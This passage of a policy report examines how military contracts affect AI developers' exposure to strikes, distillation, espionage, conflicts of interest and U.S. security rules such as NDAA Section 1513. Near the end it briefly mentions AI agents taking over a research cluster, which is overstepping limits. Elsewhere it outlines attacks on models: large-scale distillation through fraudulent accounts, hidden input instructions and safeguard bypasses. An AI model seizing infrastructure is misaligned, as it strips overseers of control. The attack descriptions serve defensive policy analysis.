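Iran also had a legal reason to describe the data centres as military, so its public explanation is weak evidence of its real motive. Under the law of war, a data centre is a lawful target only if it contributes to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. This depends on how the military uses, or will use, the particular building, so the company's contracts do not settle the matter. An attacker must also establish that use beforehand, so Iran could not lawfully bomb a building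 to find out what it was for.

Iran's lists of future targets suggest mixed motives. In March the Tasnim news agency, which has ties to the Revolutionary Guards, named about 30 sites belonging to companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palantir, according to Desmarais (2026). MediaPost's *Iran Names Amazon, Google, Microsoft 'Legitimate Targets'* reported that the companies had links to Israel and that militaries used their technology. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026) reported that on 31 March the Guards threatened 18 companies and called American technology and AI firms "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets".

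The 18 companies included Google, Microsoft, Palantir and Boeing, which all do military work, but also the bank JPMorgan Chase and the car maker Tesla. They did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, although American forces were reportedly using Claude in the war. Amazon was not among them either, though its Bahrain facility was reportedly struck the next day. If Iran had chosen companies mainly for supplying AI to the military, Anthropic would have been an obvious choice. Iran seems to have preferred famous American companies with offices or buildings in the region.

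The attacks show that an enemy may target a military supplier's commercial buildings even without evidence that those buildings serve the military. Location also mattered, because the Gulf data centres were within range of Iranian drones and missiles. A developer without a military contract could face the same danger if it rented servers in one of them.

OpenAI is directly exposed to this risk as a partner in Stargate UAE, a huge data centre campus planned for Abu Dhabi. According to BOL News' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*, the UAE is considering spreading the project over several sites, putting some of it underground and adding drone and missile interceptors. Mediafax's *Nu doar rafinăriile sunt bombardate* reported that some insurers have stopped covering data centres in risky regions. A developer would probably lose mainly computing capacity in a strike, because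 it can keep copies of its weights elsewhere.

### Copying a model's answers

Distillation, or training another model on the original's answers, gives a copier much less than stealing the weights would. It usually produces a weaker model, whereas a thief with the weights can run the original without the developer's safeguards. But distillation requires only accounts with the developer's public service, not a break-in.

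In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude in this way. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* (2026), MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot sought similar skills in 3.4 million exchanges, and DeepSeek collected examples of reasoning in about 150,000.

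Commercial value explains this well, since coding is one of the main things customers pay for. When Anthropic published its findings in February 2026, Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems. But the copiers used the public service, which would have taught them nothing about the military's work. They would have had the same commercial reason to copy Claude if the Pentagon had never bought it. Whatever the copiers intended, someone could still put the resulting models to military use.

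Distillation is also the kind of theft that a military contract is least likely to encourage. A classified deployment adds no public accounts, so it gives copiers no new access. Developers expose themselves to distillation by offering a good model that anyone can use.

### Spies and thieves

The evidence of theft from inside developers is patchier. Axios' *U.S. AI companies face daunting espionage risks* (2024) describes the indictment of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Prosecutors said he began in 2021, shortly after a Chinese AI start-up offered him a senior job. That was four years before Google's frontier AI agreement with the Pentagon, and the job offer suggests a commercial motive.

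In April 2025 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government, published a report on the security of AI data centres. National security officials and data centre operators had told the firm that attackers had stolen intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre. In a separate incident, attackers targeted a component whose failure would have shut down a similar data centre for months. TIME's *Exclusive Report* does not name the companies or the attackers, or specify what intellectual property was stolen, so outsiders cannot tell whether either company's military work was a factor.

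In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee with trying to record conversations through a device hidden behind a television in a company conference room. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, called protecting AI secrets one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. But the charge was only for illegal recording, and the employee's lawyer pointed out that prosecutors had not accused him of stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*.

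OpenAI had already been warning its staff about spies. In one training scenario, a stranger with a child befriended an employee at a playground and asked about the employee's work. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. The warnings show that the companies take the threat seriously, but those Mint describes concern company secrets in general, not military work.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI, said he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were inside both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports no proof of this. Coxon also said that Silicon Valley's AI companies vet staff lightly, while defence contractors such as SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) run strict background checks. If he is right about this difference, defence work can make a developer harder to infiltrate. But OpenAI is also a defence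 contractor, so a contract evidently doesn't bring strict vetting to a whole company by itself.

A Financial Times investigation in December 2026 raised a similar doubt. The research organisation RAND had devised a five-level scale for protecting model weights, and security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three. Such protection is enough to stop many criminals but not the most capable foreign governments, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its defences were insufficient against such governments, and said no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

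By then OpenAI had held a classified contract for nine months, and Anthropic had supplied defence and intelligence agencies from 2024 until its exclusion. This work may have improved the protection of the model weights held on government networks, but it had not made the companies' own systems secure enough to stop a determined state from stealing the weights.

### What the government asks for and what it offers

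At a conference on 4 June 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said companies should be "careful and thoughtful" about the "weaponization potential" of their models. He was worried that they were releasing what amounted to "cyber weapons", such as Anthropic's Mythos. News coverage presented his remarks as a call to safeguard models against exploitation, but the words Stassis quotes are about what other people could do with a released model, not how well a developer guards its weights.

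Michael wanted companies to let the government examine such models for 30 days. Officials could use the time to find weaknesses in power grids or hospitals before criminals had the same tool. He said that OpenAI, Google and "even Anthropic", which the Pentagon had excluded three months earlier, had agreed this was a good idea.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, provides for a voluntary review of frontier models. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

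In return, the agencies may share their assessments with developers, and a new clearinghouse run with the industry coordinates the search for software flaws and distributes patches, which developers could use on their own networks. Government access to an unreleased model also creates a risk, because such a model is particularly valuable to a thief. The order therefore requires protections on the government's side against hacking and disloyal insiders, but it does not specify whether officials receive a copy of the weights or only query the model on the developer's machines.

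Neither this help nor the help in the White House memorandum depends on a defence contract, which weakens the argument that developers need one to get government protection.

A contract can still give a developer more specific information about threats, for example through the briefings in the 2025 agreements. Yet Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said in December that AI companies would benefit from access to classified threat assessments. Her comment suggests that their defence work had not given them enough of this information, although she may not know what officials had told them in secret.

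Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said AI companies could do much more to protect themselves and "should frankly be required to". Isolating systems and restricting employees' access would slow a company's research, so a company that took these precautions alone might fall behind its rivals. The government could reduce that disadvantage by requiring the same precautions of every frontier developer, with or without a military contract.

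### Separating the contract from the model

If the Pentagon's suppliers suffer more attacks than other AI companies, the cause may be the quality of their models, which attracts both armed forces and thieves, rather than the contracts. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argued that Chinese intelligence services were very likely targeting American developers, and attributed this to the race to build AI as capable as humans. On that account, developers would be targets even if they sold nothing to the Pentagon.

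A fair test would compare two developers with similarly capable models, before and after one of them signs a military contract. Suppose each records 100 attempted intrusions a month before the contract. Afterwards, the supplier records 150 and the other company 140. Of the supplier's 50 additional attempts, 40 probably reflect the growing value of AI in general, which leaves ten that might be due to the contract. Even those ten could be the result of better monitoring, which a new defence supplier may install and which would detect attempts it would previously have missed.

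The 2025 agreements are a poor basis for such a test because four leading developers joined at almost the same time. The events of February 2026 are more promising because OpenAI gained a classified contract on the day the Pentagon announced that it would exclude Anthropic. If military work attracts many attacks, attempts against OpenAI should have risen compared with those against Anthropic. But the military kept using Claude for months, and in April Anthropic released Mythos to outside users, which gave spies a new reason to be interested in the company. The useful period for comparison may have lasted only a few weeks.

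Investigators could learn more from what intruders look for once they are inside. Weights and training methods are valuable to both commercial rivals and armies. An intruder who ignores them and searches for the names of engineers with clearances, or for a military version of the model, is probably there because of the developer's military contract. No public case of espionage or copying fits that description. However, governments would have good reason to keep such a case secret, so the lack of public cases is only modest evidence that none has occurred.

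A military contract probably raises a developer's risk of sabotage more than its risk of theft. Stolen weights are worth about the same to a commercial thief whether or not soldiers use the model. A government at war has much more reason to disable or tamper with a model if its enemy's forces depend on it. The Pentagon and its suppliers might therefore see little change in the number of attacks in peacetime and a sharp increase once fighting starts. To detect that increase, they would need every developer to record both failed and successful attacks in the same way, starting before a war.

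## Executives, officials and investors with interests on both sides

Some people have a legitimate place on both sides of a defence purchase. Executives of AI companies advise the Army part-time, and officials may own shares in companies that supply the Pentagon. They have a conflict of interest if a private interest, such as a salary or an investment, could influence how they carry out a public duty. The conflict is actual if their duties include a decision that would affect the private interest, and only apparent if they have no such decision to make but an outsider could still reasonably doubt their impartiality. Even an actual conflict doesn't prove misconduct, because the person may step aside from the decision.

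Conflicts of interest can weaken security. An official with an interest in a supplier might review it leniently or ignore a warning about its model. An executive who knows what the military plans to buy might use that knowledge to beat a rival whose product is safer. Anyone who would lose money if a fault became public has a reason not to report it.

### The American rules

American law relies mainly on disclosure and on recusal, which means staying out of a decision. Most of the rules apply to the official rather than the contract, so they still apply when the Pentagon uses an other transaction agreement.

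| Rule | What it requires | Does it apply to other transaction agreements? |
|---|---|---|
| Financial disclosure | Senior officials report their investments publicly | Yes |
| Recusal, 18 U.S.C. § 208 | Officials stay out of matters that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of a spouse, minor child or outside employer | Yes |
| Former employers | Pentagon officials stay out of matters involving a company they have left, for two years | Yes |
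| Former officials | They may never represent a company to the government on a specific matter they worked on, and some must wait a year before accepting a contractor's pay | Yes; the law on prototype agreements extends procurement ethics rules to them |
| Organisational conflicts | Contracting officers avoid or reduce conflicts within a company | Only if officials write similar terms into the agreement |

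The recusal law still lets an official with a conflict take part if they obtain a written waiver. It also covers only "particular matters", such as a contract, and not broad policy, such as whether the Army should use more AI.

A company has an organisational conflict if, for example, it tests a product it also sells, or helps write the requirements for a contract and then bids for it. The rules on these conflicts are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which does not govern other transaction agreements. The rules would have been directly relevant to the developers that signed the 2025 agreements, because those developers forecast the risks of their own models.

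### An under secretary's investments

Emil Michael invested widely in technology companies before he became under secretary for research and engineering. In his ethics agreement (U.S. Office of Government Ethics, 2025), he promised to sell his shares in Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, NVIDIA and Oracle within 90 days of his confirmation. In May 2026, the Pentagon chose Google and the other three companies as suppliers for its classified networks, along with others. If Michael sold the shares on time, those conflicts of interest had ended months earlier.

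The ethics agreement does not mention xAI. In August 2026 four Democratic lawmakers asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate several awards, including xAI's. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD IG re Corruption in Pentagon Awards Process* (2026), Michael held a stake in xAI worth between $500,000 and $1 million when the company won its award in July 2025. The lawmakers cited a supplement to his financial disclosure, dated a week after the ethics agreement. They wrote that he later sold the stake on the orders of the Office of Government Ethics, for a profit of $24 million.

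The lawmakers described Michael as responsible for the Pentagon's AI work at the time of the award. If his duties included decisions about xAI, he had an actual conflict of interest. But an official may own shares in a supplier if he takes no part in decisions about it. The lawmakers did not say whether Michael had recused himself or had any part in choosing xAI, whose agreement came from CDAO. Their letter includes no reply from him.

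Such a stake could affect security, because an official with shares in xAI would have had a financial reason to play down the two agencies' warnings about Grok. However, the Pentagon's need to replace Claude is at least as good an explanation for its decision to use Grok. No public evidence connects Michael's shares to the handling of the warnings.

Recusal can itself create a security problem. If the Pentagon's chief technology officer owns shares in a supplier and is recused from decisions about it, he cannot press the company to repair a dangerous fault. His subordinates would have to do so, knowing that their boss would lose money if they cancelled the contract. Selling the shares before taking office avoids both problems.

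Michael also kept his shares in Perplexity, an AI search company on whose board he had served. Gizmodo, citing an investigation by The Lever, valued them at $2 million to $10 million and suggested they might have influenced his push to exclude Anthropic, which it called a rival of Perplexity. He had promised to stay out of any matter that would directly and predictably affect his interest in Perplexity. Perplexity had no direct contract with the Pentagon and would not obviously gain from Anthropic's exclusion, so the promise probably did not cover the dispute, and the conflict of interest seems to be apparent rather than actual.

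Even an apparent conflict of interest was unfortunate because the Pentagon based its designation of Anthropic largely on Michael's own assessment of whether the company's leaders could be trusted. Others cannot easily check a judgement about someone's attitude for bias, as they could check a laboratory test by repeating it. The Pentagon's case would have been more convincing if an official without investments in AI companies had made the assessment.

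### Detachment 201

On 13 June 2025 the U.S. Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. According to the Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025), two of them, Shyam Sankar and Andrew Bosworth, were the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta. The others were Kevin Weil, who ran product development at OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, an adviser to the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab. McGrew had been OpenAI's chief research officer until November 2024.

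They serve part-time as senior advisers on "targeted projects" to help the Army adopt technology quickly. Desmarais reported that the Army also invited other executives to express interest. Three more joined in June 2026, including the chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare and a managing director of a venture capital firm. The Next Web reported that the members can advise senior military officials directly.

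The executives kept their jobs in industry and did not intend to recuse themselves from business dealings with the Pentagon. An Army spokesman said they were "not making acquisition decisions" and that favouring a company would not be in the Army's interest. The Army also said it would try to prevent conflicts between the officers' duties and their employers, according to Breaking Defense (2025). In July 2025 the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the appointments, MeriTalk reported.

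The Army's defence is partly convincing. The recusal law covers reserve officers while they are on duty, so Weil could not lawfully help the Army decide whether to buy from OpenAI. But an adviser can influence a purchase long before anyone chooses a supplier. If an executive persuaded a general that the Army needs AI agents able to act across all its networks, the Army might hold a fair competition for such agents without asking whether they should have such broad access.

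The executives may also learn which of the Army's problems remain unsolved and how much it will spend on them. Procurement law forbids them to pass on bids or an agency's evaluation of bids, but they will still know everything else they have heard when they return to their companies. The public also has little means of checking for conflicts of interest, because the law requires public financial disclosure only from officers at the rank of brigadier general and above, not from lieutenant colonels.

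Weil took his oath three days before OpenAI's first agreement with the Pentagon began, which looks bad. There is no public evidence that he influenced the agreement, which came from CDAO, not the Army, and the two sides must have been negotiating before he joined. Nor is there public evidence that any member of the detachment has passed on secrets or weakened a security review.

Rank could also discourage criticism. A captain who finds that OpenAI's model leaks data might hesitate to write a harsh report if one of the company's executives advises the generals. But an executive who knows the model well might recognise the fault immediately and have the authority at the company to get it fixed. The Army could keep this benefit and reduce the danger by sending test results to officials outside the executive's chain of command.

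Suppliers have an even more prominent advisory role in Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare that Hegseth announced in September 2026. Its leaders are Elon Musk; Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the weapons maker Anduril; and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. Musk's company SpaceX owns xAI and had won more than $8 billion in defence contracts in 2026, according to WXXI News' *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (2026). Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, said the contractors "all want to sell stuff".

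The Pentagon replied that MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, was responsible for the analysis and recommendations and would apply safeguards against conflicts of interest. The Pentagon did not disclose whether Musk and Luckey were temporary government employees or contractors. Painter pointed out that their status determines which ethics rules they must follow. The study looks 10 to 20 years ahead, so it is unlikely to affect how officials test Grok now. But it could shape what the Pentagon wants from later models, and the two men may see plans that their competitors cannot.

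### Reflection AI and 1789 Capital

The American rules do even less about conflicts involving an official's political allies or their relatives. Reflection AI, one of the suppliers chosen in May 2026, had raised $2 billion the previous October. Reuters reported that its backers include 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm where Donald Trump Jr., the president's eldest son, is a partner. According to the lawmakers' August letter, 1789 Capital has reportedly also invested in SpaceX. If so, the firm has a stake in two of the eight suppliers.

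An official who approves Reflection's model has an actual conflict of interest only if the official, or someone whose finances the law treats as the official's own, stands to gain. Trump Jr. is an adult and a private citizen, and the recusal law does not apply to the president. The conflict is therefore apparent rather than actual. An official might favour the company to please the president's family, even if nobody asks them to. An expert quoted in the lawmakers' letter said officials could reasonably consider it "a dangerous thing" to act against the family's financial interests.

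Trump Jr. and his firm deny any impropriety. His adviser Arthur Schwartz said that all of 1789 Capital's investments are "passive minority positions" and that the firm is not involved in the companies' operations (Egan, *Democratic senators sound the alarm on Pentagon backing firms*, 2026). IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Audit Targets 'Improper Influence' Risks* reported that Trump Jr.'s spokesman has said Trump Jr. plays no part in the companies' dealings with federal agencies. The Pentagon says that investors and political connections "play absolutely no role" in its funding decisions. These replies were about 1789 Capital's investments and Pentagon funding in general, not about Reflection.

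The best evidence of political pressure concerns Vulcan Elements, a rare earth magnet maker in which 1789 Capital has also invested. In August 2026 Representative Jamie Raskin demanded records from 1789 Capital in a letter that summarised ProPublica's reporting on a $620 million Pentagon loan to Vulcan. According to Raskin (2026), a White House adviser initiated the request, and Pentagon staff worked late to complete the deal. The letter says that the Pentagon was considering dozens of companies for funding, and that only Vulcan's deal began with a top presidential aide. 1789 Capital's lawyer, Bill Burck, said the firm had replied to Raskin in September and pointed out several factual errors, according to IBTimes UK's *Defence Contractor Secured Up to $980M in Military Deals*.

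If ProPublica's account is right, the White House can speed up a Pentagon decision that benefits one of the firm's companies. But that decision was about a loan for making magnets, and neither Raskin nor the four lawmakers mentioned Reflection in their letters. The Pentagon also had ordinary reasons to choose Reflection. It wanted more than one supplier, and its choice of NVIDIA at the same time suggests that officials were looking for open models, which NVIDIA also makes.

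An assessor who found a weakness in Reflection's model might be afraid to delay its approval. The risk is greater for a newcomer, because it has no record on classified networks and officials have been trying to admit new suppliers faster. Nobody has publicly identified such a weakness or shown that anyone asked for a lenient review.

An audit that the inspector general announced on 20 November may reveal more. It will review how the Pentagon makes awards, including its controls against "improper influence" and its protection of nonpublic information. The auditors will give priority to large awards, in industries that include "super intelligence", according to RedState's *The Pentagon Has Flunked Nine Straight Audits* (2026). The Ukrainian news site LB.ua's *Генеральний інспектор Пентагону проведе масштабний аудит оборонних контрактів* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists the four armed services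 and two investment offices as subjects of the audit, but not CDAO, so the auditors may not examine the main agreements with AI developers.

Congress is also considering stricter rules. One proposal, described in the lawmakers' letter, would stop the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital from buying shares in companies in which the president, senior officials or their families hold a stake. It would not have prevented the agreement with Reflection, under which the Pentagon uses the company's software but does not buy its shares.

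### Faculty's work on AI safety and drones

Faculty, a London consultancy, has tested AI models for the British government and worked on AI for military drones. It has carried out tests since 2023 for the government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI* reported that the company had at least £26.6 million in government contracts. Faculty was also working with Hadean, a British start-up, on software to identify subjects and track moving objects.

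*AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech* (Jolly, 2025) reported that, according to Hadean, Faculty had experience putting AI models on drones. Digital Watch's *Faculty AI develops AI for military drones* reported that Faculty did not disclose whether its work extended to lethal drones. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, told The Guardian (2025) that Faculty had "questions to answer" about how it kept its advice to the institute unbiased and avoided exploiting what it learned there. The government department responsible for the institute declined to discuss individual contracts.

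Faculty's commercial work may have created a more direct conflict than the drones, which were the focus of press coverage. The company resells other companies' models, notably OpenAI's, and advises customers on using them, but does not develop frontier models itself. If it also tested OpenAI's models for the institute, a damaging result could have hurt its own sales, and a damaging result for a rival model could have helped them. It is not publicly known which models Faculty tested for the institute, or whether its contract kept the testers apart from the sales staff.

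The drone work raises a different concern, that Faculty might discover how to get past a model's safeguards while testing it, which would be valuable to a company that builds military systems. Using that knowledge to make a drone's software more secure would be harmless. But if Faculty hid a weakness from the developer to gain an advantage, the developer could not fix it and other customers would remain exposed. There is no public evidence that Faculty has hidden a weakness or softened a test result.

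When Sifted asked about the criticism, Faculty's van der Lem said many people had "treated it as an advert". He also argued that Britain and Europe need to control their own defence supply chains. That is a fair reason for a British company to do military work, but it leaves open whether Faculty is independent as a tester.

### Why governments borrow people anyway

Governments have a good reason to accept some conflicts of interest. Few people understand how frontier models fail, and most of them work for a developer, used to work for one or own shares in one. A government that refused help from anyone connected to the industry would have to rely on officials who might not know what to ask, as happened at DISA with Microsoft's escorts.

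The government can use an expert's knowledge without letting the expert judge their own employer. An OpenAI executive could teach Army testers how to look for backdoors, and testers with no stake in the result could then examine OpenAI's models. The Army could also ask its part-time officers to disclose their shares publicly and put their recusals in writing. They would lose some privacy, and a few might decline to serve. Faculty's testers could have worked under similar terms, with a contract barring them from selling the models they tested.

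Some appointees have accepted stricter terms than the law requires. Warren (2025) wrote to Michael before his confirmation that his predecessor, Heidi Shyu, and more than a dozen other Biden appointees had agreed to stay out of matters involving their former employers for four years. Warren asked Michael to do the same, and not to accept pay from any company he had dealt with in office for four years after leaving. His ethics agreement, written 18 days later, keeps him out of matters involving former employers for two years, as the law requires. It also bars him from handling matters that affect a company with which he is negotiating a job. But it cannot stop an official from treating a supplier leniently in the hope of working there one day, a risk that Warren's limit on later pay would have reduced.

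## The American law on security requirements for AI contractors

In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to write security requirements for the companies that supply it with AI, in Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law on defence policy. Ferraro (2026), in *CMMC For AI?*, an analysis for a law firm's clients, called it "an important first". The 2025 agreements with frontier developers left security terms to negotiation, and Section 1513 could replace some of that negotiation with a standard for every supplier. But Congress let the Pentagon decide the scope of the requirements and set no date for finishing them.

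### What Section 1513 requires

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, requires the defence secretary to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI that the Pentagon acquires. He must then make contractors follow it by amending the defence supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation or taking "other similar action".

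Congress defined the technology broadly, as any AI system the Pentagon acquires and "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle". These include the model's weights, its source code, the methods and data used to develop it, and the software used to test whether it is trustworthy. The requirements apply to any company with a "contract or other agreement" to develop, deploy, store or host such technology. That wording seems to cover the other transaction agreements that OpenAI and its rivals signed in 2025, and it also covers a cloud company that only hosts a model.

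The framework must cover risks from insiders, deliberate tampering, the theft or accidental exposure of systems and data, and supply chain problems such as counterfeit parts and data poisoning. It must also cover staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) concluded that the new standards, together with a separate policy for the Pentagon itself, could help the department prepare for threats from both outsiders and insiders. But the only insiders Congress mentioned are the Pentagon's own staff, even though a developer's employees can reach a model's weights earlier and more easily. The list of risks is not exhaustive, so the Pentagon could add those employees.

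The requirements must be proportional to the harm that would follow if someone stole or tampered with the technology, and the most capable AI systems take priority. The strictest requirements set a very demanding standard for a commercial company, because they must give protection similar to that of national security systems, which the government uses for intelligence, military command and classified information.

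Congress also told the secretary to weigh the benefit of reducing security risks against the disadvantage of slowing AI development and deployment. This is sensible in principle, but delays are easier to observe than reductions in risk. If a rule delayed each new model by three weeks and cut the yearly chance of a theft from 5 per cent to 3 per cent, the delay would appear in the monthly reports on speed that Hegseth requires, while nobody could observe the lower risk. In *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, Kraus (2026) suggested that the Pentagon might carry out another part of the act, on assessing AI models, less cautiously than its text implies, but he thought that Congress and the Pentagon agreed more closely on cybersecurity.

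### From a framework to a contract clause

The Pentagon must build the framework on existing schemes as far as possible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which it assesses its contractors' cybersecurity. CMMC has three levels, and the middle one has 110 requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified defence information. CMMC is meant to protect the Pentagon's information on a contractor's computers. The weights of a commercial model belong to the developer and normally contain none of that information, so CMMC does not obviously protect them, although an extension under Section 1513 could.

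After writing the framework, the Pentagon would have to change its acquisition rules, and contracting officers would have to put the new clause into contracts. Assessors would then need to learn how to inspect a training cluster. Ferraro pointed out that CMMC began with the defence act for fiscal year 2020, but its final rules arrived only in autumn 2025. Requirements for AI that took as long would arrive in about 2031.

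A clause in the defence supplement might still not cover the companies that matter most. Amending the supplement would not change other transaction agreements, so to cover those the Pentagon would have to use its power to take "other similar action", such as instructing officials to write the same terms into every AI prototype agreement. The requirements would apply to a developer that sells through an intermediary only if the intermediary had to pass them on.

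Congress may also narrow the supplement. According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), the House version of the defence act for fiscal year 2027 would limit which of the supplement's clauses apply to commercial products. A model that anyone can buy looks like a commercial product, so unless the Pentagon or Congress made an exception, its developer could argue that the new security clause did not apply. The House also wants a team to clear a backlog of changes to the supplement, which suggests that a new clause might be delayed.

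### The Pentagon's own policy and the missed dates

Section 1512 of the same act concerns the security of AI systems the Pentagon uses. Its text appears in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025).

| | Section 1512 | Section 1513 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose practices it governs | The Pentagon's | Contractors' |
| What the Pentagon must produce | A department-wide policy, and a review of current practices | A framework, then requirements for contractors |
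| Threats listed | Tampering, data leaks, instructions hidden in a model's input, copying of the model, attempts to bypass its safeguards, supply chain attacks | Insiders, supply chain attacks, tampering, theft, accidental exposure |
| Deadlines | Policy by 16 June 2026; report to Congress by 31 August 2026 | Status update to Congress by 16 June 2026; none for the framework or the requirements |

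Sections 1512 and 1513 are easy to confuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) attributes some details of Section 1513, such as the concern about counterfeit parts, to Section 1512. The difference matters to a developer because the Pentagon could comply with Section 1512 by training its own staff and monitoring its own networks, without asking the developer to change anything.

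Neither the policy nor the framework appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Pentagon may have sent Congress the status update and the August report privately, which would be ordinary practice, or it may have finished the policy without releasing it. But developers cannot prepare for the requirements until they see them.

The August report would be especially useful. It must assess the risks of authorised and unauthorised AI software at the Pentagon, identify gaps in the Pentagon's defences and recommend ways to close them. To complete it, officials would have had to consider Grok and the first months of GenAI.mil.

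A separate provision, Section 6601, comes closer to protecting the developer itself. Kraus explains that it directs the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. A company without a defence contract could use this guidance too, but following it is voluntary for all companies.

### RAND's five security levels

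Analysts usually rate developers on a five-level scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. The report identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting an unknown software flaw, and defines each level by the attacker it should usually stop. The table summarises the measures for each level, which also includes the measures for the levels below it.

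| Level | Attacker | Attacker's rough resources | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic precautions, such as prompt software updates |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Thorough ordinary company security, such as multi-factor login and monitoring |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, checks on insiders, realistic test attacks |
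| 4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Encryption of the weights even while in use, strict limits on data leaving the system |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Fully isolated networks for training, hardware that gives out answers but never the weights |

Unlike RAND's scale, Section 1513 ties its strictest requirements to the importance of the AI system and to the protection that government systems already have. An official can apply that standard by copying existing controls, whereas an official using RAND's scale must ask whether the controls would stop a particular attacker. The difference matters because a training cluster doesn't work like a classified network. Researchers constantly run new code on it and move very large files, so controls borrowed from an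 office network might satisfy an assessor and still let a spy take data out.

When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not claim it could stop states that specifically targeted it. The security assessments that the Financial Times reported in December 2026 still placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three, well below the top level. If the Pentagon took the phrase about national security systems literally, its most capable suppliers might have to move up one or two levels to keep their contracts.

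There is no agreed estimate of what level five would cost. Nevo and colleagues thought that a developer would need years of work and help from national security agencies to reach it. Guards and locked rooms would be cheap compared with a frontier data centre, so the larger cost is probably slower research. For example, if isolation made a $10 billion-a-year research programme 10 per cent less productive, the developer would lose work worth about $1 billion a year. The government could reduce this cost by paying for secure hardware that several developers could use.

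### One contract, two possible rules

Suppose a developer trains a model on its own cluster and sells it to the public. It has a single agreement with the Pentagon, which runs a copy of the model on a Secret network. The Pentagon could write a rule that covers only the military copy or also the cluster where the developer trained the model.

| System | Rule for the military copy | Rule that includes the training cluster |
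|---|---|---|
| Machines on the Secret network | Covered | Covered |
| Delivery of the weights to that network | Covered, at least from the handover | Covered from start to finish |
| Storage that holds the original weights | Not covered | Covered |
| Training cluster and training data | Not covered | Covered |
| Accounts of researchers who can reach the cluster | Not covered | Covered |
| Servers that run the public version | Not covered | Covered only if the rule applies to every copy of the weights |
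| Next model, still in training | Not covered | Protected in practice if it uses the same cluster |

The narrow rule would add little, because a thief would target the less protected copy on the developer's cluster. If the yearly chance of theft were 1 per cent for the military copy and 10 per cent for the cluster copy, and the two were independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 10.9 per cent. Halving the risk to the military copy would reduce that only to about 10.5 per cent, while halving the risk to the cluster copy would reduce it to about 6 per cent.

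The narrow rule would also do nothing about tampering during training. It would not have applied to the research cluster that OpenAI's agents took over in July 2026, even if the models on that cluster had later gone to the military.

The text better supports the broader rule. Congress expressly included the data used to develop a model, which a supplier normally keeps on its own systems, and the companies that "develop" AI as well as those that host it. A developer could reply that the framework's stated purpose is to reduce risks to the Pentagon from using AI, and that a theft from the developer's cluster mainly harms the developer. The requirements must also be "narrowly tailored" where practicable. However, Congress told the Pentagon to consider the foreign policy risks of a stolen model, which are the same whichever copy the thief takes.

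A developer's next model is harder to fit into the law, because Section 1513 covers AI that the Pentagon has acquired, and the Pentagon has not yet acquired a model that is still in training. A developer could keep that model on a separate, less secure cluster and move it to a more secure one only when a sale was likely. Its most advanced weights would then have the weakest protection against theft.

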